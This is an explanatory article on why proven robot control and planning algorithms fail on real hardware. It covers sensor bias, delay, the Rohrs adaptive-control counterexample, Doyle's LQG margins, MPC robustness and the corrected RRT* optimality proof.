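# Why Proven Robot Algorithms Fail in Practice: Convergence and Optimality Guarantees on Physical Machines

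## What a convergence or optimality proof says about a robot

A robot's software estimates where the machine is, plans a route for it and converts the remaining error into motor commands many times a second. Researchers publish many of the algorithms for these jobs with a proof, such as a proof that the error will shrink to zero or that the planner will find the optimal path. Each proof applies to a set of equations that model the robot, its sensors and its surroundings. A physical robot follows those equations only roughly, and sometimes the difference is large enough that the proven result no longer holds.

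A very small example has most of the difficulty in it. A wheeled robot has to stop at a set distance from a wall. Let e(k) be the error in that distance after k steps, positive if the robot is too far away. At each step the robot measures the error and drives a fraction a of it, so that

e(k+1) = (1 − a)e(k).

Engineers call a the gain. With a = 0.5, the error halves at every step, so a robot that starts 1 m off is 50 cm off after one step, 25 cm off after two, and less than 1 mm off after ten. In general, e(k) = (1 − a)^k e(0), which goes to zero for any starting error if and only if a is between 0 and 2. This is a complete and correct proof of convergence.

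### What the theorems promise

Convergence means that an algorithm's output, or a robot's state, approaches a limit as the steps or the time increase. This alone is a weak guarantee because it doesn't limit how long the approach takes. An error that halved once a century would still converge. Control theorists therefore like to prove a rate as well. *New Stability Conditions for Linear Difference Equations using Bohl-Perron Type Theorems* (Berezansky and Braverman, 2009) defines a system as exponentially stable if the error after n steps is at most Mλⁿ times the largest starting error, for some fixed M and some λ below 1. The wall-stopping robot satisfies this with M = 1 and λ = 0.5.

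A controlled system is stable if it stays near its target, or returns to it, after a disturbance. In *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, a textbook based on a Stanford course, Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) loosely define stability as behaviour that stays within bounds. Soon afterwards, they say a controller is not stable when it leaves the system swinging back and forth for ever, even though the swing never grows. The robot at the wall swings in this way at a = 2, where an error of 1 m becomes −1 m, then 1 m again. Whether it counts as stable depends on whether the theorem requires the system to return to its target or only to stay near it.

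A safety theorem shows that the state never leaves a chosen set, such as the positions in which the robot is not touching the wall. Convergence does not imply safety. At a = 1.2 the error shrinks fivefold at each step but changes sign, so a robot that starts 1 m too far from the wall ends its first move 20 cm too close. If its target is 15 cm from the wall, it hits the wall before it converges. Safety does not imply that the robot gets anything done, either. Kress-Gazit, Eder and colleagues (2020), in *Formalizing and Guaranteeing Human-Robot Interaction*, separate safety from liveness, the ability to eventually reach a desired state. In their example, an aircraft's control system must never be in take-off and landing modes at once (safety), and the aircraft must eventually reach cruising altitude (liveness).

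An optimality proof shows that no alternative in a stated class has a lower cost, as defined by whoever chose the cost. For the linear quadratic regulator, a standard controller, Gammelli and colleagues list four conditions: the dynamics are linear, the cost is quadratic in the error and the control effort, the controls can stabilize every unstable motion, and every such motion affects the cost. Under these conditions, exactly one controller is optimal, and it also brings the state to zero. But the designer sets the weights on error and effort, and with other weights a different controller is optimal. For planners that search by random sampling, the usual result is asymptotic optimality, which means that the cost of the best path found approaches the best possible cost as the number of samples goes to infinity. Gammelli and colleagues note that this provides "no finite-sample guarantee".

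### From the model to the machine

All these theorems have the form "if the robot behaves like this, then". Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, a survey of 104 papers on machines under software control, set out a scheme that makes the "if" explicit. An abstract guarantee is a property proved of a mathematical model of a robot, along with any data behind the model, such as calibration logs or a training set. An operational guarantee is the same property claimed of the physical robot in its real surroundings, where an observation could refute it. An assumption is a condition, testable in principle, that must hold for the abstract guarantee to carry over to the robot. In words, their formula is:

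abstract guarantee + true assumptions ⇒ operational guarantee

The proof for the robot at the wall assumes, among other things, that the sensor reports the true error, the reading is fresh when the robot uses it, the wheels cover exactly the commanded distance, and the wall stays where it is. An engineer could test each of these assumptions with a tape measure and a stopwatch. Li and colleagues did not count assumptions like "the environment behaves reasonably", because nobody could show them to be false.

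They also describe an assumption as a necessary condition for the guarantee, but the correct formula they give is weaker than that. When an assumption fails, the proof no longer supports the claim about the robot, though the robot may still behave well.

*The Past, Present and Future of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Lee, 2015) states what Edward Lee calls the Kopetz principle, named after Hermann Kopetz, which holds that any definitive statement about a system's stability, timeliness or safety is about a model of the system. *Determinism* (Lee, 2021) makes the same argument about determinism. Lee still considers models useful. A scientist's model has to match the thing it describes, but an engineer's model is often a specification written first, which the machine then has to match. An engineer who finds a false assumption can therefore either revise the model and prove a better theorem or change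 the machine, for example by buying a better sensor, which is sometimes cheaper.

### One imperfection at a time

If the sensor reads too high by a constant b, the robot corrects e(k) + b instead of e(k), which gives e(k+1) = (1 − a)e(k) − ab. Setting e(k+1) equal to e(k) shows that the error settles at −b. This value doesn't depend on the gain a, so tuning the gain can't remove the error. If the sensor reads 2 cm too long, the robot stops 2 cm too close to the wall.

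This failure is also hard to notice because the measured error m(k) = e(k) + b obeys m(k+1) = (1 − a)m(k) exactly. It halves at every step and goes to zero, so an engineer who had only the robot's log would see the behavior the theorem predicts.

Now replace the bias with random noise that has mean zero and variance s² and is independent from one step to the next. The error never settles; it jitters around zero. Its variance V stops changing once V = (1 − a)²V + a²s², and so

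V = a·s²/(2 − a).

With a = 0.5 this is s²/3, and noise with a standard deviation of 1 cm leaves a jitter of about 6 mm. A gain of 0.1 would cut the jitter to about 2 mm, but the error would then take between six and seven steps to halve. A gain of 1.8, which satisfies the convergence theorem's condition, would raise the jitter to 3 cm. Gammelli and colleagues likewise warn that very large gains tend to amplify measurement noise in real controllers. Noise also changes which gain is best. In the ideal model a = 1 is best because it removes the whole error in one move. With noise, it passes the full 1 cm on to the robot's position, so the best gain depends on how much slower a correction the designer will accept to reduce the jitter.

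Averaging N independent readings before each move divides the noise variance by N but does not change a bias. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar result for controllers trained by trial and error under a safety constraint. If training starts from a safe controller, the violation of the constraint stays, with high probability, below a bound with two parts. More trial runs per update shrink the first part but not the second, which comes from bias in the estimates.

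Delay does a different sort of damage. Give the robot a perfect sensor again, but let each reading arrive one step late:

e(k+1) = e(k) − a·e(k−1).

Substituting e(k) = z^k into the delayed loop's equation gives z² − z + a = 0, whose roots determine the growth per step. When a exceeds 1/4, the two roots are complex, with size √a. At a = 1.2, the ideal loop divides the error by five at each step. With the delay, the robot rocks back and forth with a period of a little under six steps. The swing grows by a factor of √1.2, about 1.095, per step, so after ten steps it is about two and a half times as large.

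A delay of one step reduces the range of working gains from 0 < a < 2 to 0 < a < 1. *Optimality and sustainability of delayed impulsive harvesting* (2022), which is not about robots, gives the general root condition behind this result and the upper limit on the gain for a delay of k steps, 2cos(kπ/(2k + 1)). That limit is about 0.62 for two steps and 0.45 for three, so the cautious gain of 0.5 still converges with a delay of two steps but diverges with three. With a delay of one step it converges, but the error takes two steps to halve and the robot overshoots. Berezansky and Braverman quote a condition under which a gain of at most 1/4 would avoid the oscillation. A bias or a little noise reduces accuracy in proportion to its size, whereas a delay can have rather little effect up to a threshold and make the error diverge beyond it.

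### Four ways a guarantee can fail

The proof may be wrong. A published argument can skip a case or apply a lemma outside its conditions, and then it doesn't establish the property even for the model. Mathematicians find such gaps by rechecking the proof. Machine-checked proofs, in which a program such as Lean or Rocq has verified every step, almost rule them out. A counterexample, meaning a model that meets every stated condition but lacks the property, shows that the theorem itself is false. Successful runs on a robot cannot prove the theorem true, because they test only a few of the infinitely many cases it covers.

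A proof can also be right while one of its assumptions is false, as with the bias, the noise and the delay. Mathematics can show that an assumption matters. The calculation for a = 1.2, for example, shows that convergence at that gain needs fresh readings, but only a measurement on the robot can show whether its readings are late. Mestres and colleagues ran their trained controllers on a humanoid and a small drone. They report that the experiments did not meet the theorem's minimum number of trial runs or its limit on step size, and that they have no tight figures for the biases. The drone still avoided its obstacles, and the team achieved better safety in practice than the theorem's loose bound. The trials are decent evidence about those robots on those tasks, but the theorem adds little to that evidence until someone closes the gap between its assumptions and the experiments.

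A third possibility is that the program differs from the algorithm. Gammelli and colleagues give the linear quadratic regulator both as a formula and as a few lines of Python. The minus sign is in the control law in the formula, but inside the gain matrix in the Python. Both versions are correct, but a student who took the gain from the code and the control law from the text would have two minus signs, and the controller would push the system away from its target. For the robot at the wall, the same mistake turns 1 − a into 1 + a, and the error grows by half at every step. The program can also differ in its timing. De Niz's *Scalable Assurance of Cyber-Physical Systems* requires the software to compute the right action, such as full braking, at the right time, and requires the right physical effect to follow. A convergence theorem usually addresses the physical effect and assumes that the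 computation and timing are correct.

Tests are good at finding this kind of fault. *Testing CPS with Design Assumptions Based Metamorphic Relations and Genetic Programming* describes how engineers can check control software against the guarantees that control theory provides when the design assumptions hold. If the assumptions hold in a test and the guarantee still fails, the likely cause is an error in the program, or else in the proof. Passing a test shows only that the tested input produced no fault.

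Finally, a proof may be sound and apply to the robot, yet establish the wrong property. Potential-field planners treat the goal as an attracting force and obstacles as repelling ones, and move the robot downhill in the combined potential. Gammelli and colleagues explain that the robot can converge to a point inside a U-shaped obstacle, where the forces cancel, instead of reaching the goal. Similarly, a robot that never leaves its charger satisfies most safety theorems. A seminar report from Dagstuhl, the German computer science centre, makes the same point about computer security, where a trivial way to prevent anything bad is to ensure that nothing happens at all. Trials can also test for the wrong property. *Physical AI* (2026) describes a simulated robot that earns credit for pushing a part in to the right depth, although the part would not hold in a real fixture.

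Sometimes another theorem closes this gap. Mestres and colleagues wanted to limit the probability of leaving the safe set at any time during a run, but training directly on that probability tended to stall. They trained on a running total of safety costs instead, and proved that keeping the total within its limit also keeps the probability within its limit, up to a correction they calculate.

Proof-checking software cannot detect a badly chosen property, because every step of the proof is valid. Detecting one takes someone who knows what the robot is for. A controlled trial can reveal the problem if its measure of success is close enough to the real task. It also tests the proof, assumptions, program and purpose together, which is an advantage but means that a failed trial seldom identifies the cause without more work. Accident records come from real surroundings, which no trial fully reproduces,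 but they often omit the hours of operation without incident needed to calculate a failure rate. Literature surveys show what researchers write down. Li and colleagues warn that an assumption missing from the papers may still be present in deployed systems, and that page limits could explain some of the omissions.

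## Stability proofs defeated by dynamics the model left out

The example of the delayed robot at the wall shows, without an experiment, that a gain of 1.2 works only when readings are fresh. Control theorists build similar examples to find out which assumptions a stability proof needs. The best-known one concerns adaptive control, in which the controller changes its own gains while it runs.

### How an adaptive controller gets its proof

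Engineers use adaptive control when they don't know a machine's parameters in advance, as with an arm that lifts loads of unknown weight. In model-reference adaptive control, the designer specifies a reference model that describes how the machine should respond to a command. The controller compares the machine's response with the model's and adjusts its gains to reduce the difference.

Take a plant (the control engineer's word for the machine under control) whose output y changes at the rate y′ = −y + 2u, where u is the controller's signal to the motor. The designer wants it to follow the reference model y_m′ = −3y_m + 3r, where r is the operator's command. The controller applies u = k_y·y + k_r·r. With k_y = −1 and k_r = 1.5 the plant would match the model exactly, but the designer doesn't know the plant, so the controller starts from a guess and moves the gains at the rates

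k_y′ = γ·y·e and k_r′ = γ·r·e, where e = y_m − y.

The constant γ sets the speed of adaptation. If the command is positive and the output is below the model's, e is positive and k_r rises, as one would expect.

The proof uses the quantity V = e²/2 + (p² + q²)/γ, where p and q are the errors in the two gains. When V is differentiated, every term containing p or q cancels, leaving V′ = −3e². V therefore never grows, so the error e and the gains stay bounded, and a further standard step shows that e goes to zero. This holds for any starting gains and any bounded command. But V′ contains no term that drives p and q to zero, and once e is zero the gains stop changing, whatever their values.

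The terms cancel because a gain error reaches e through a single first-order lag. In general, the proof depends on the plant's relative degree, the number of poles (roots of the transfer function's denominator) minus the number of zeros (roots of its numerator). The plant here has the transfer function 2/(s + 1), so its relative degree is one. Its output never lags a sinusoidal input by more than 90°, a quarter of a cycle. Each additional pole can add up to another 90° of lag.

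Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1982) pointed out in *Robustness of Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* that all the stability proofs of about 1980 required the designer to know the plant's relative degree, the number of poles minus the number of zeros. With that number, the designer could keep the phase of the error loop within 90° at every frequency. For digital controllers, the plant's delay had to be a known, whole number of sampling periods. Physical machines rarely meet these requirements because they have unmodelled dynamics, such as motor lag or flexing that the model leaves out, and every such effect can add poles.

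### The Rohrs plant

The MIT group first proved that the adaptation law can amplify an error without limit. The law multiplies the error e by a signal w (the command or the plant's output) and integrates the product, and the controller then multiplies the integral by w again. Suppose w = b + c·sin ωt and e = a·sin ωt. The product averages ac/2, so its integral grows like act/2, and the second multiplication produces a sinusoid of amplitude ac²t/2. This amplitude is c²t/2 times that of the error. With c = 1, that factor is 5 after ten seconds and 50 after a hundred.

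An unbounded gain does no harm to the textbook plant, because the proof relies on phase and holds at any gain. The group therefore gave the controller a plant with more phase lag:

y = [2/(s + 1)] · [229/(s² + 30s + 229)] u.

The second factor, the unmodelled part, is fast and heavily damped. It passes slow signals almost unchanged, so an engineer who tested the plant with slow commands would conclude that it was 2/(s + 1). The true plant has relative degree three. With fixed gains, the first-order model is stable for every k_y below 0.5, but the true plant is stable only for k_y between about −17 and 0.5. The simulations started with k_y = −0.65, well inside that range, and k_r = 1.14, using the reference model 3/(s + 3) and γ = 1.

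The command was r = 0.3 + 1.85 sin 16.1t. At 16.1 radians per second, about two and a half cycles a second, the output lags the command by exactly half a cycle, so it swings in the opposite direction, with only about 7% of the command's amplitude. The product r·e is then positive on average, so k_r rises, which increases both the opposing swing and the error. The growing swing also drives k_y down. In the simulation, the oscillation and the gains grew roughly in proportion to time until the loop gain passed one and the system became violently unstable.

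A larger but slower command, 0.3 + 2.0 sin 8t, caused no instability. This is probably because, at 8 radians per second, the true plant can reproduce the model's response to the sinusoid with safe gains, calculated as k_r = 1.28 and k_y = −5.1. At 16.1 radians per second, the only gains that reproduce it are k_r = 0 and k_y = −17, which put the system on the edge of instability.

A designer could simply forbid fast commands, and the group accepted that this would help. Disturbances are harder to forbid. Set the command to zero and let the sensor read y + d, where d is a disturbance. The model's output is zero, so e = −(y + d), and the rule for the feedback gain becomes

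k_y′ = −γ(y + d)².

The right-hand side is never positive, so k_y moves only towards −17 as long as any disturbance is left in the reading. For a constant d, the reading settles near d/(1 − 2k_y), so the drift slows as the gain grows but doesn't stop. If the drift is slow compared with the rest of the loop, k_y takes roughly 7,200/(γd²) seconds to get from −0.65 to −17.

*Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues, 1983) simulated this case with d = 3.0. The output held a constant error for a long time before the system went unstable. With a constant command of 2.0, disturbances of 0.5 sin 16.1t and 0.5 sin 8t each caused instability too. Under 0.5 sin 8t, the output appeared to settle into a steady ripple while k_y drifted away, so an operator who watched only the output would have had little warning. With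 less damped unmodeled dynamics, 100/(s² + 8s + 100), a disturbance of 0.1 sin 8t was enough to cause instability.

These disturbance runs replace those in the 1982 version, which reported instability from disturbances of a few millionths. Bernie Cyr and Peter Kokotovic had pointed out errors in the earlier simulations. The correction did not affect the unbounded gain result or the runs with a sinusoidal command.

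Control engineers call this the Rohrs counterexample, although it doesn't refute any of the theorems, because the plant has the wrong relative degree and so violates one of their stated conditions. It shows that even a slight violation, from dynamics too fast to notice in ordinary use, can do serious harm.

### Repairs and what they assume

Rohrs and colleagues concluded that engineers could not use the existing algorithms "with confidence in practical designs". Many replies accepted the mathematics but changed the conditions. Petros Ioannou and Kokotovic had already proved in 1982 that the loop stays stable near its starting point if the unmodelled dynamics are much faster than the modelled ones.

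Brian Anderson's *Failures of Adaptive Control Theory and Their Resolution* (2005) reviews the episode and a related failure called bursting. When the command varies little, the gains drift until the loop becomes unstable. The resulting oscillation supplies the information that the adaptation lacked, so the gains return to good values, and then the drift begins again. One remedy is to adapt slowly and use a command that varies enough at frequencies where the model is accurate but has little energy above them. The gains then converge firmly enough to withstand small disturbances. This assumes that the designer can choose the command, but a robot that has to hold a camera steady needs a command that barely varies.

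Other repairs alter the adaptation law. A dead zone switches adaptation off while the error is below a threshold, and its proof requires a bound on the error that disturbances can cause. Projection keeps the gains inside a chosen set, which helps only if the set contains good gains and excludes dangerous ones. To choose that set for the Rohrs plant, the designer would have to know about the limit at −17. Leakage, or σ-modification, adds a term that pulls each gain back towards zero. This stops the drift, but the pull continues even when there is no drift to correct, so the gains settle short of their ideal values. A variant, e-modification, weakens the pull as the error shrinks.

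Nguyen writes in *Adaptive Control for Linear Uncertain Systems with Unmodeled Dynamics Revisited* that robust methods of this kind give up the guarantee that the tracking error goes to zero, and that the problems do not disappear entirely unless the designer knows the nature of the uncertainty. Nguyen works at NASA, where unstable adaptive control had contributed to the crash of an X-15 research aircraft. In one of Nguyen's examples, the standard law's gain drifts upward without limit even though the disturbance and the plant's state both decay to zero.

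Nguyen's own fix changes the feedback rule to k_y′ = γ(y·e − ν·y²·k_y), where ν sets the strength of the added damping. If the uncertainty could destabilize the plant, the proof requires ν to stay below a limit that depends on the size of the uncertainty. On the Rohrs plant, ν also has a lower limit. With very fast adaptation, the loop behaves like one with a fixed feedback gain of −2/ν, so ν must exceed 0.117 to keep that gain above −17. Nguyen chose 0.426, which gives a phase margin of 45°, so the loop could tolerate another 45° of lag before becoming unstable. But the output then settles about 10% short of a constant command.

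The stability result holds, but Nguyen calculated ν from the full transfer function, including the factor that the original designer was assumed not to know. Engineers find the strength of leakage and e-modification by trial and error.

Fast adaptation also makes the standard law very sensitive to delay. In another of Nguyen's simulations, a delay of 2 milliseconds destabilized it. With ν = 0.2, the loop could tolerate a delay of up to 0.28 seconds, but its output settled at 1.5 instead of the reference model's 1. That 50% error is too large for most robots, so a designer would have to give up some of the delay tolerance to gain accuracy.

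### A proven adaptive law on a cheap motor

*Real-Hardware Deployment of a Nussbaum-Function PID Controller* (Zafaranchizadeh Moghaddam, Tveretina and Zaraki, 2026) reports the same one-way drift in a different controller. Hamed Rahimi Nohooji and Holger Voos had published an adaptive version of PID control, the common method that combines the error, its integral and its rate of change. Their version uses a Nussbaum function, which lets a controller work when the motor's positive direction is unknown. They proved that all the signals stay bounded and simulated the controller on a two-link arm. The 2026 study tested it on one wrist joint of a Niryo NED3 Pro arm. The joint had to swing 10° either side of centre every 20 seconds for five minutes.

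The controller multiplies its action by N(ζ) = ζ² cos ζ, where ζ changes at a rate equal to a gain times the square of a combined error signal. While that gain is positive, ζ can only grow, just as k_y could only fall in the Rohrs example. Friction, coarse position readings and limited motor current kept the error from settling to zero. When the controller was transferred directly from the paper to the motor, ζ started at 0.886 and grew by 0.729, passing π/2 (about 1.571). At π/2 the cosine is zero, so the controller has no effect, and beyond that point its action has the wrong sign.

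The boundedness proof allows this because ζ can keep changing until the gain's sign is correct again. Before then, at ζ = π, the gain is about twenty times its starting size in the wrong direction, and the theory sets no limit on the motor's current. On the real joint, the mean absolute error was 10.476°, compared with about 6.4° for a motor that stayed still at the centre.

The team added a leak on ζ above a threshold, a small push in the direction of the desired motion to overcome friction, and extra damping when the error was large. They also kept ordinary safeguards, such as limits on the current and a freeze on adaptation when the command hit its limit, and used 79 trials on the motor to help choose the settings.

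| Five-minute run | Direct transfer | With additions |
|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute error | 10.476° | 1.054° |
| Largest error | 34.785° | 6.530° |
| Share of time with the command at its limit | 45.0% | 1.2% |
| Growth in ζ | 0.729 | 0.194 |

The improved controller has no stability proof of its own, and its figures come from the best single run, without repeats. An early version of it had already cut the mean error to 1.231°, and Zafaranchizadeh Moghaddam and colleagues credit most of the gain in average accuracy to the safeguards and the friction push. They did not test an ordinary PID controller on the same joint. They also knew the motor's direction, so the Nussbaum function had no unknown sign to resolve. The study is good evidence of how the direct transfer failed, but it gives little support for using this adaptive law on such a motor.

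### Optimal controllers with no margin

Controllers with fixed gains can be just as fragile. A linear quadratic regulator that measures every state is not only optimal but also stays stable if the motor's true gain is anywhere above half the assumed value, or if the loop picks up almost 60° of extra phase lag. Most robots can't measure every state, so designers feed the regulator with estimates from a Kalman filter, which combines a model's predictions with noisy measurements. The combination, called linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) control, is optimal for a linear plant with Gaussian noise, but *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (Doyle, 1978) showed that it has no guaranteed tolerance for errors in gain or phase.

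John Doyle's proof is an example with two states:

x₁′ = x₁ + x₂ + w and x₂′ = x₂ + u + w.

Here w is random noise, and the sensor reads x₁ with some noise of its own. Suppose the motor delivers m times what the controller asks for, while the filter assumes m = 1. Let q be the weight that the designer puts on errors and n the intensity of w. With f = 2 + √(4 + q) and h = 2 + √(4 + n), stability requires

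m < 1 + 1/(fh).

If q and n are both 60, then f and h are both 10, and a motor 1% stronger than assumed makes the loop unstable. Larger values of q and n shrink this margin toward zero. Even the smallest values allow the motor to be only 6.25% stronger than assumed, and a robot's motor strength can vary by more than that as its battery drains.

This is a counterexample because the plant meets every condition of the optimality theorem and still lacks the margin. The theorem remains true, but it concerns only the plant in the model. Doyle's result does not show that every LQG controller is fragile. In the example, one noise source pushes both states equally. If the designer designs the filter as if the noise entered only where the motor acts, with an intensity of a million (and q = 1), the true gain can rise sixfold or fall by almost half without destabilizing the loop. The filter is then not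 optimal for the original noise. Doyle suggested giving up some optimality in this way, and told designers to test the margins of each design.

Model predictive control plans a short sequence of commands from the current state, applies the first, and then plans again. The usual stability proof shows that the objective value of the best plan falls at every step. In *Examples when nonlinear model predictive control is nonrobust*, Grimm, Tuna and colleagues (2004) constructed controllers for which this proof holds, yet arbitrarily small disturbances destabilize them. The same group's *Examples of zero robustness in constrained model predictive control* (2003) attributes the problem, in its abstract, to limits on the state or to short planning horizons with a fixed end condition. This can happen while the optimizer still finds feasible plans, so it may never report an error.

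Frequent replanning can make a controller less robust to noise. For example, a robot driving towards a pillar might choose to pass it on whichever side of the centre line the robot is already on. If the robot moves sideways at 1 m/s and plans every 10 milliseconds, it gets 1 cm off the line before it plans again. A position error slightly larger than that can reverse its choice, and repeated reversals take it into the pillar. In *Hybrid MPC*, Tuna, Sanfelice and colleagues found that the tolerable noise in such problems necessarily shrinks to zero with the sampling period, and they proposed two modifications to the controller.

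The cost of the best plan often jumps at a boundary like this centre line. A controller tolerates small disturbances if a continuous cost-like function proves its stability, a result that Pannocchia et al. (2011) credit to the Grimm group. Allan, Bates and colleagues (2016) report in *On the inherent robustness of optimal and suboptimal MPC* that the common case of a linear model, a quadratic cost and linear constraints has this tolerance.

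A controller can be robust even when its optimal cost jumps. Allan and Rawlings (2018), in *Inherent robustness of discontinuous MPC*, re-examined a notorious system in which one command u moves the first state by u and the second by u³. Only a discontinuous controller can stabilize it, and the cost of the best three-step plan jumps along a curve that reaches the target. They proved that the predictive controller is still robust. Its first move takes the system into a region that the curve never enters, and the jump shrinks to zero near the target.

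### From possible to frequent

These examples prove that failure is possible, but they were chosen because they fail, so they can't be used to estimate a failure rate. Pannocchia et al. note that most industrial predictive controllers use designs that ignore disturbances. If zero robustness were common among them, operators would probably have noticed, though this evidence is indirect and we can infer little from it about robots.

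Rohrs and colleagues' claim that instability "can result with high probability" goes beyond their evidence, because they calculated no probability and chose the plants and inputs themselves. Their better argument is that every machine has some unmodelled dynamics and some disturbance, so an unrepaired adaptive law will drift on nearly all of them. How soon it fails depends on the size of the disturbance, d. By the rough formula for a constant disturbance, the Rohrs plant reaches the edge of instability in about 13 minutes when d = 3. When d = 0.03 it takes about three months, so a robot that reloads its starting gains every morning would never reach that point.

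## Optimal path planning: a gap in a proof and limits in finite time

The stability theorems for adaptive control were correct, but the Rohrs plant violated one of their stated conditions. By contrast, the optimality proof for RRT*, one of the most widely used optimal path planners, was missing a step, and the repair came eight years later.

### How RRT* works

A planner searches the robot's configuration space, where each point specifies the position of every joint. An arm with six joints has a six-dimensional space, and obstacles rule out parts of it. Those parts are usually too complicated to compute exactly, so sampling-based planners pick points at random and test them for collisions.

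The older RRT algorithm (short for rapidly-exploring random tree) grows a tree of collision-free motions outwards from the start. It finds paths quickly, but they are often poor. Karaman and Frazzoli (2011), in *Sampling-based Algorithms for Optimal Motion Planning*, proved that its best path almost surely stays worse than the optimum however many samples it draws. They introduced RRT* to fix this. It repeats four steps:

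1. Sample: pick a random collision-free configuration.
2. Extend: find the nearest node of the tree and move from it in a straight line towards the sample, by at most a set step length. If the line is free of collisions, its end becomes a new node.
3. Choose a parent: among the nodes within a radius r of the new node, connect it to the one that gives it the cheapest path from the start.
4. Rewire: for each of those neighbours, check whether a path through the new node would be cheaper than its current path. If so, make the new node its parent.

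Suppose the path from the start to a neighbour is 5 m long. If the new node is 2 m from the start along the tree and 1.5 m from the neighbour, rewiring shortens the neighbour's path to 3.5 m. Every path that continues from the neighbour also becomes 1.5 m shorter.

The radius shrinks as the tree grows. For n nodes in d dimensions, Karaman and Frazzoli set

r = γ(log n/n)^(1/d),

capped at the step length. The number of nodes within this radius grows only like log n, which keeps each round cheap. Their theorem states that if γ exceeds a threshold, which depends on d and the volume of the free space, the cost of the best path converges to the optimum with probability one.

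The theorem requires that paths with some clearance, meaning a positive distance from every obstacle, can come arbitrarily close to an optimal path in shape and cost. If the only way through is a doorway exactly as wide as the robot, random sampling will not find it. The samples must be independent and uniform over the free space, or at least not too sparse anywhere. The robot must be able to follow any straight line in configuration space exactly, which a car can't do. The collision check must cover the whole line; a program that tests it only at intervals can miss a thin obstacle.

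### From ordered pairs to an ordered chain

The proof takes a path almost as short as the best one and covers it with a row of balls, small and close enough that any point in one ball lies within r of any point in the next. RRT* can closely follow the path if it connects a node in each ball to a node in the previous ball. The order of the samples matters because RRT* chooses a new node's parent from the existing nodes.

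Karaman and Frazzoli argued that every two neighbouring balls would contain a pair of samples in the right order, and concluded that RRT* would follow the whole row. In _Revisiting the Asymptotic Optimality of RRT*_ (2019), Solovey, Janson and colleagues pointed out that these pairs may not form a single chain. Suppose four samples land in three balls in the order 2, 3, 1, 2. The third and fourth samples are an ordered pair for balls 1 and 2, and the first and second are an ordered pair for balls 2 and 3. But no sample lands in ball 3 after the last one in ball 2, so no chain runs through balls 1, 2 and 3 in order.

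Rewiring acts only locally, so it may not repair such a chain. Solovey and colleagues construct a run in which the tree first reaches the goal by a long detour. Later samples land along the short route, beginning at the goal end, so the tree grows backwards along it towards the start. When a new node connects to the start, it can rewire only the neighbours within its radius. The rest of the chain still connects to the start through the detour until more samples land along the chain in a suitable order.

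The original proof also assumed that the tree's nodes are uniformly distributed, but the extend step moves many of them away from their samples. A proof-checking program would have rejected both this step and the earlier one as written. Solovey and colleagues showed that the uniformity error was harmless. They proved that once the tree has spread along the path, samples near the path become nodes without being moved, with a probability that approaches one exponentially fast.

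None of this refutes the theorem, because an ordered chain is sufficient but not necessary for RRT* to find a good path, and the constructed run is finite.

### The corrected radius

The new proof sets aside the early samples and divides the rest into equal time windows, one for each ball. It then requires a sample in ball 1 during window 1, a sample in ball 2 during window 2, and so on. The number of balls grows like 1/r, so each window contains a number of samples proportional to nr, and a share proportional to r^d of them lands in the right ball. The expected number of hits per ball is therefore proportional to n·r^(d+1). To make a miss anywhere unlikely, this number must grow at least as fast as log n, which gives

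r = γ(log n/n)^(1/(d+1)).

Time acts as an extra dimension. With this radius and a large enough γ, the probability that the path costs at most 1 + ε times the optimum tends to one, for any ε between 0 and 1.

The old radius is too small for an ordered chain when n is large. Leaving out constants, a million samples in the plane give about 270 balls with about 14 samples each. If we move along the row and take from each ball the first sample drawn after the one we took from the previous ball, each ball uses up about a fifteenth of the run, so the samples run out after about 15 balls. A proof for the old radius would therefore have to show that rewiring repairs broken chains.

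The number of neighbours is proportional to n·r^d. With equal constants, the corrected radius gives (n/log n)^(1/(d+1)) times as many as the old one. For 10,000 samples, this is about 2.7 times as many in six dimensions, where the radius is only 18% longer, and ten times as many in the plane. Each neighbour can require a collision check, so the planner processes fewer samples per second.

But the constants differ. In a six-dimensional free space of volume 1, with a best path of length 1 and again 10,000 samples, the smallest γ the original theorem allows gives about 21 neighbours. The smallest the corrected theorem allows gives about 2,500, or a quarter of the tree. The edges of the space and the cap at the step length would reduce the second figure, but at such sample sizes the corrected theorem gives little practical guidance on the radius. Its γ also depends on the length of the best path,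 which isn't known in advance, though an upper bound is enough.

Solovey and colleagues left open whether the exponent can return to 1/d, but saw the practical success of RRT* as some evidence that it can. No later proof appears to have settled the question, and newer planners use different exponents. *Sampling-Based Motion Planning with Discrete Configuration-Space Symmetries* (Cohn and Tedrake, 2025) uses 1/(d+1) in its analysis of RRT* but keeps 1/d for PRM*, a related planner that draws all its samples before joining every close pair in both directions, so the order of sampling has no effect. Tube RRT\* (2024), a planner for robot swarms, still relies on a lemma from the original proof for its optimality guarantee. *Trajectory Planning for a Multi-UAV Rigid-Payload Cascaded Transportation System* (2026), on drones that carry a load together, uses an exponent of 1/3, the original value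 for three dimensions.

There is no known case of RRT* settling on a worse path because of the old radius. An engineer whose planner works has little reason to change it because of the gap in the 2011 proof, but shouldn't cite that proof as a guarantee.

### What a fixed number of samples buys

An engineer can't tell from a theorem about the limit, even a correct one, how good the path will be after one second. Karaman and Frazzoli also proved that, outside trivial cases, the probability of having found an exactly optimal path after any finite number of samples is zero.

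Many roadmap planners connect each sample to a fixed number of nearest neighbours, typically 15. Karaman and Frazzoli proved that this shortcut loses even the guarantee of optimality in the limit, whatever the fixed number. Their version of PRM* needs more than e(1 + 1/d)·log n neighbours for n samples in d dimensions, which is about 29 for 10,000 samples in six dimensions. Fifteen neighbours meet this bound in six dimensions only up to about 110 samples.

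Shaw, Curtis and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Practical Finite Sample Bounds for Motion Planning in TAMP*, prove a bound for a fixed number of samples. It concerns a roadmap that joins all samples within a distance of 4α. Let p be the fraction of the free space that a ball of radius α fills, and let δ be the acceptable probability of failure. If the number of samples is at least the larger of

(4/p)·log₂(2/δ) and (8d/p)·log₂(13/p),

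then with probability 1 − δ the roadmap finds a path wherever one with clearance 2α exists.

For a point robot in a free area of one square metre, with a clearance of 10 cm and a 1% chance of failure, the formula gives about 22,000 samples. In six dimensions, with the same clearance and a free volume of 1, it gives about 16 billion. Shaw and colleagues also provide a numerical search that tightens the bound, to about 12,000 samples in the planar example. In their planar experiments, even the tightened bound was only accurate to within a factor of 100 to 1,000, and it was looser in higher dimensions.

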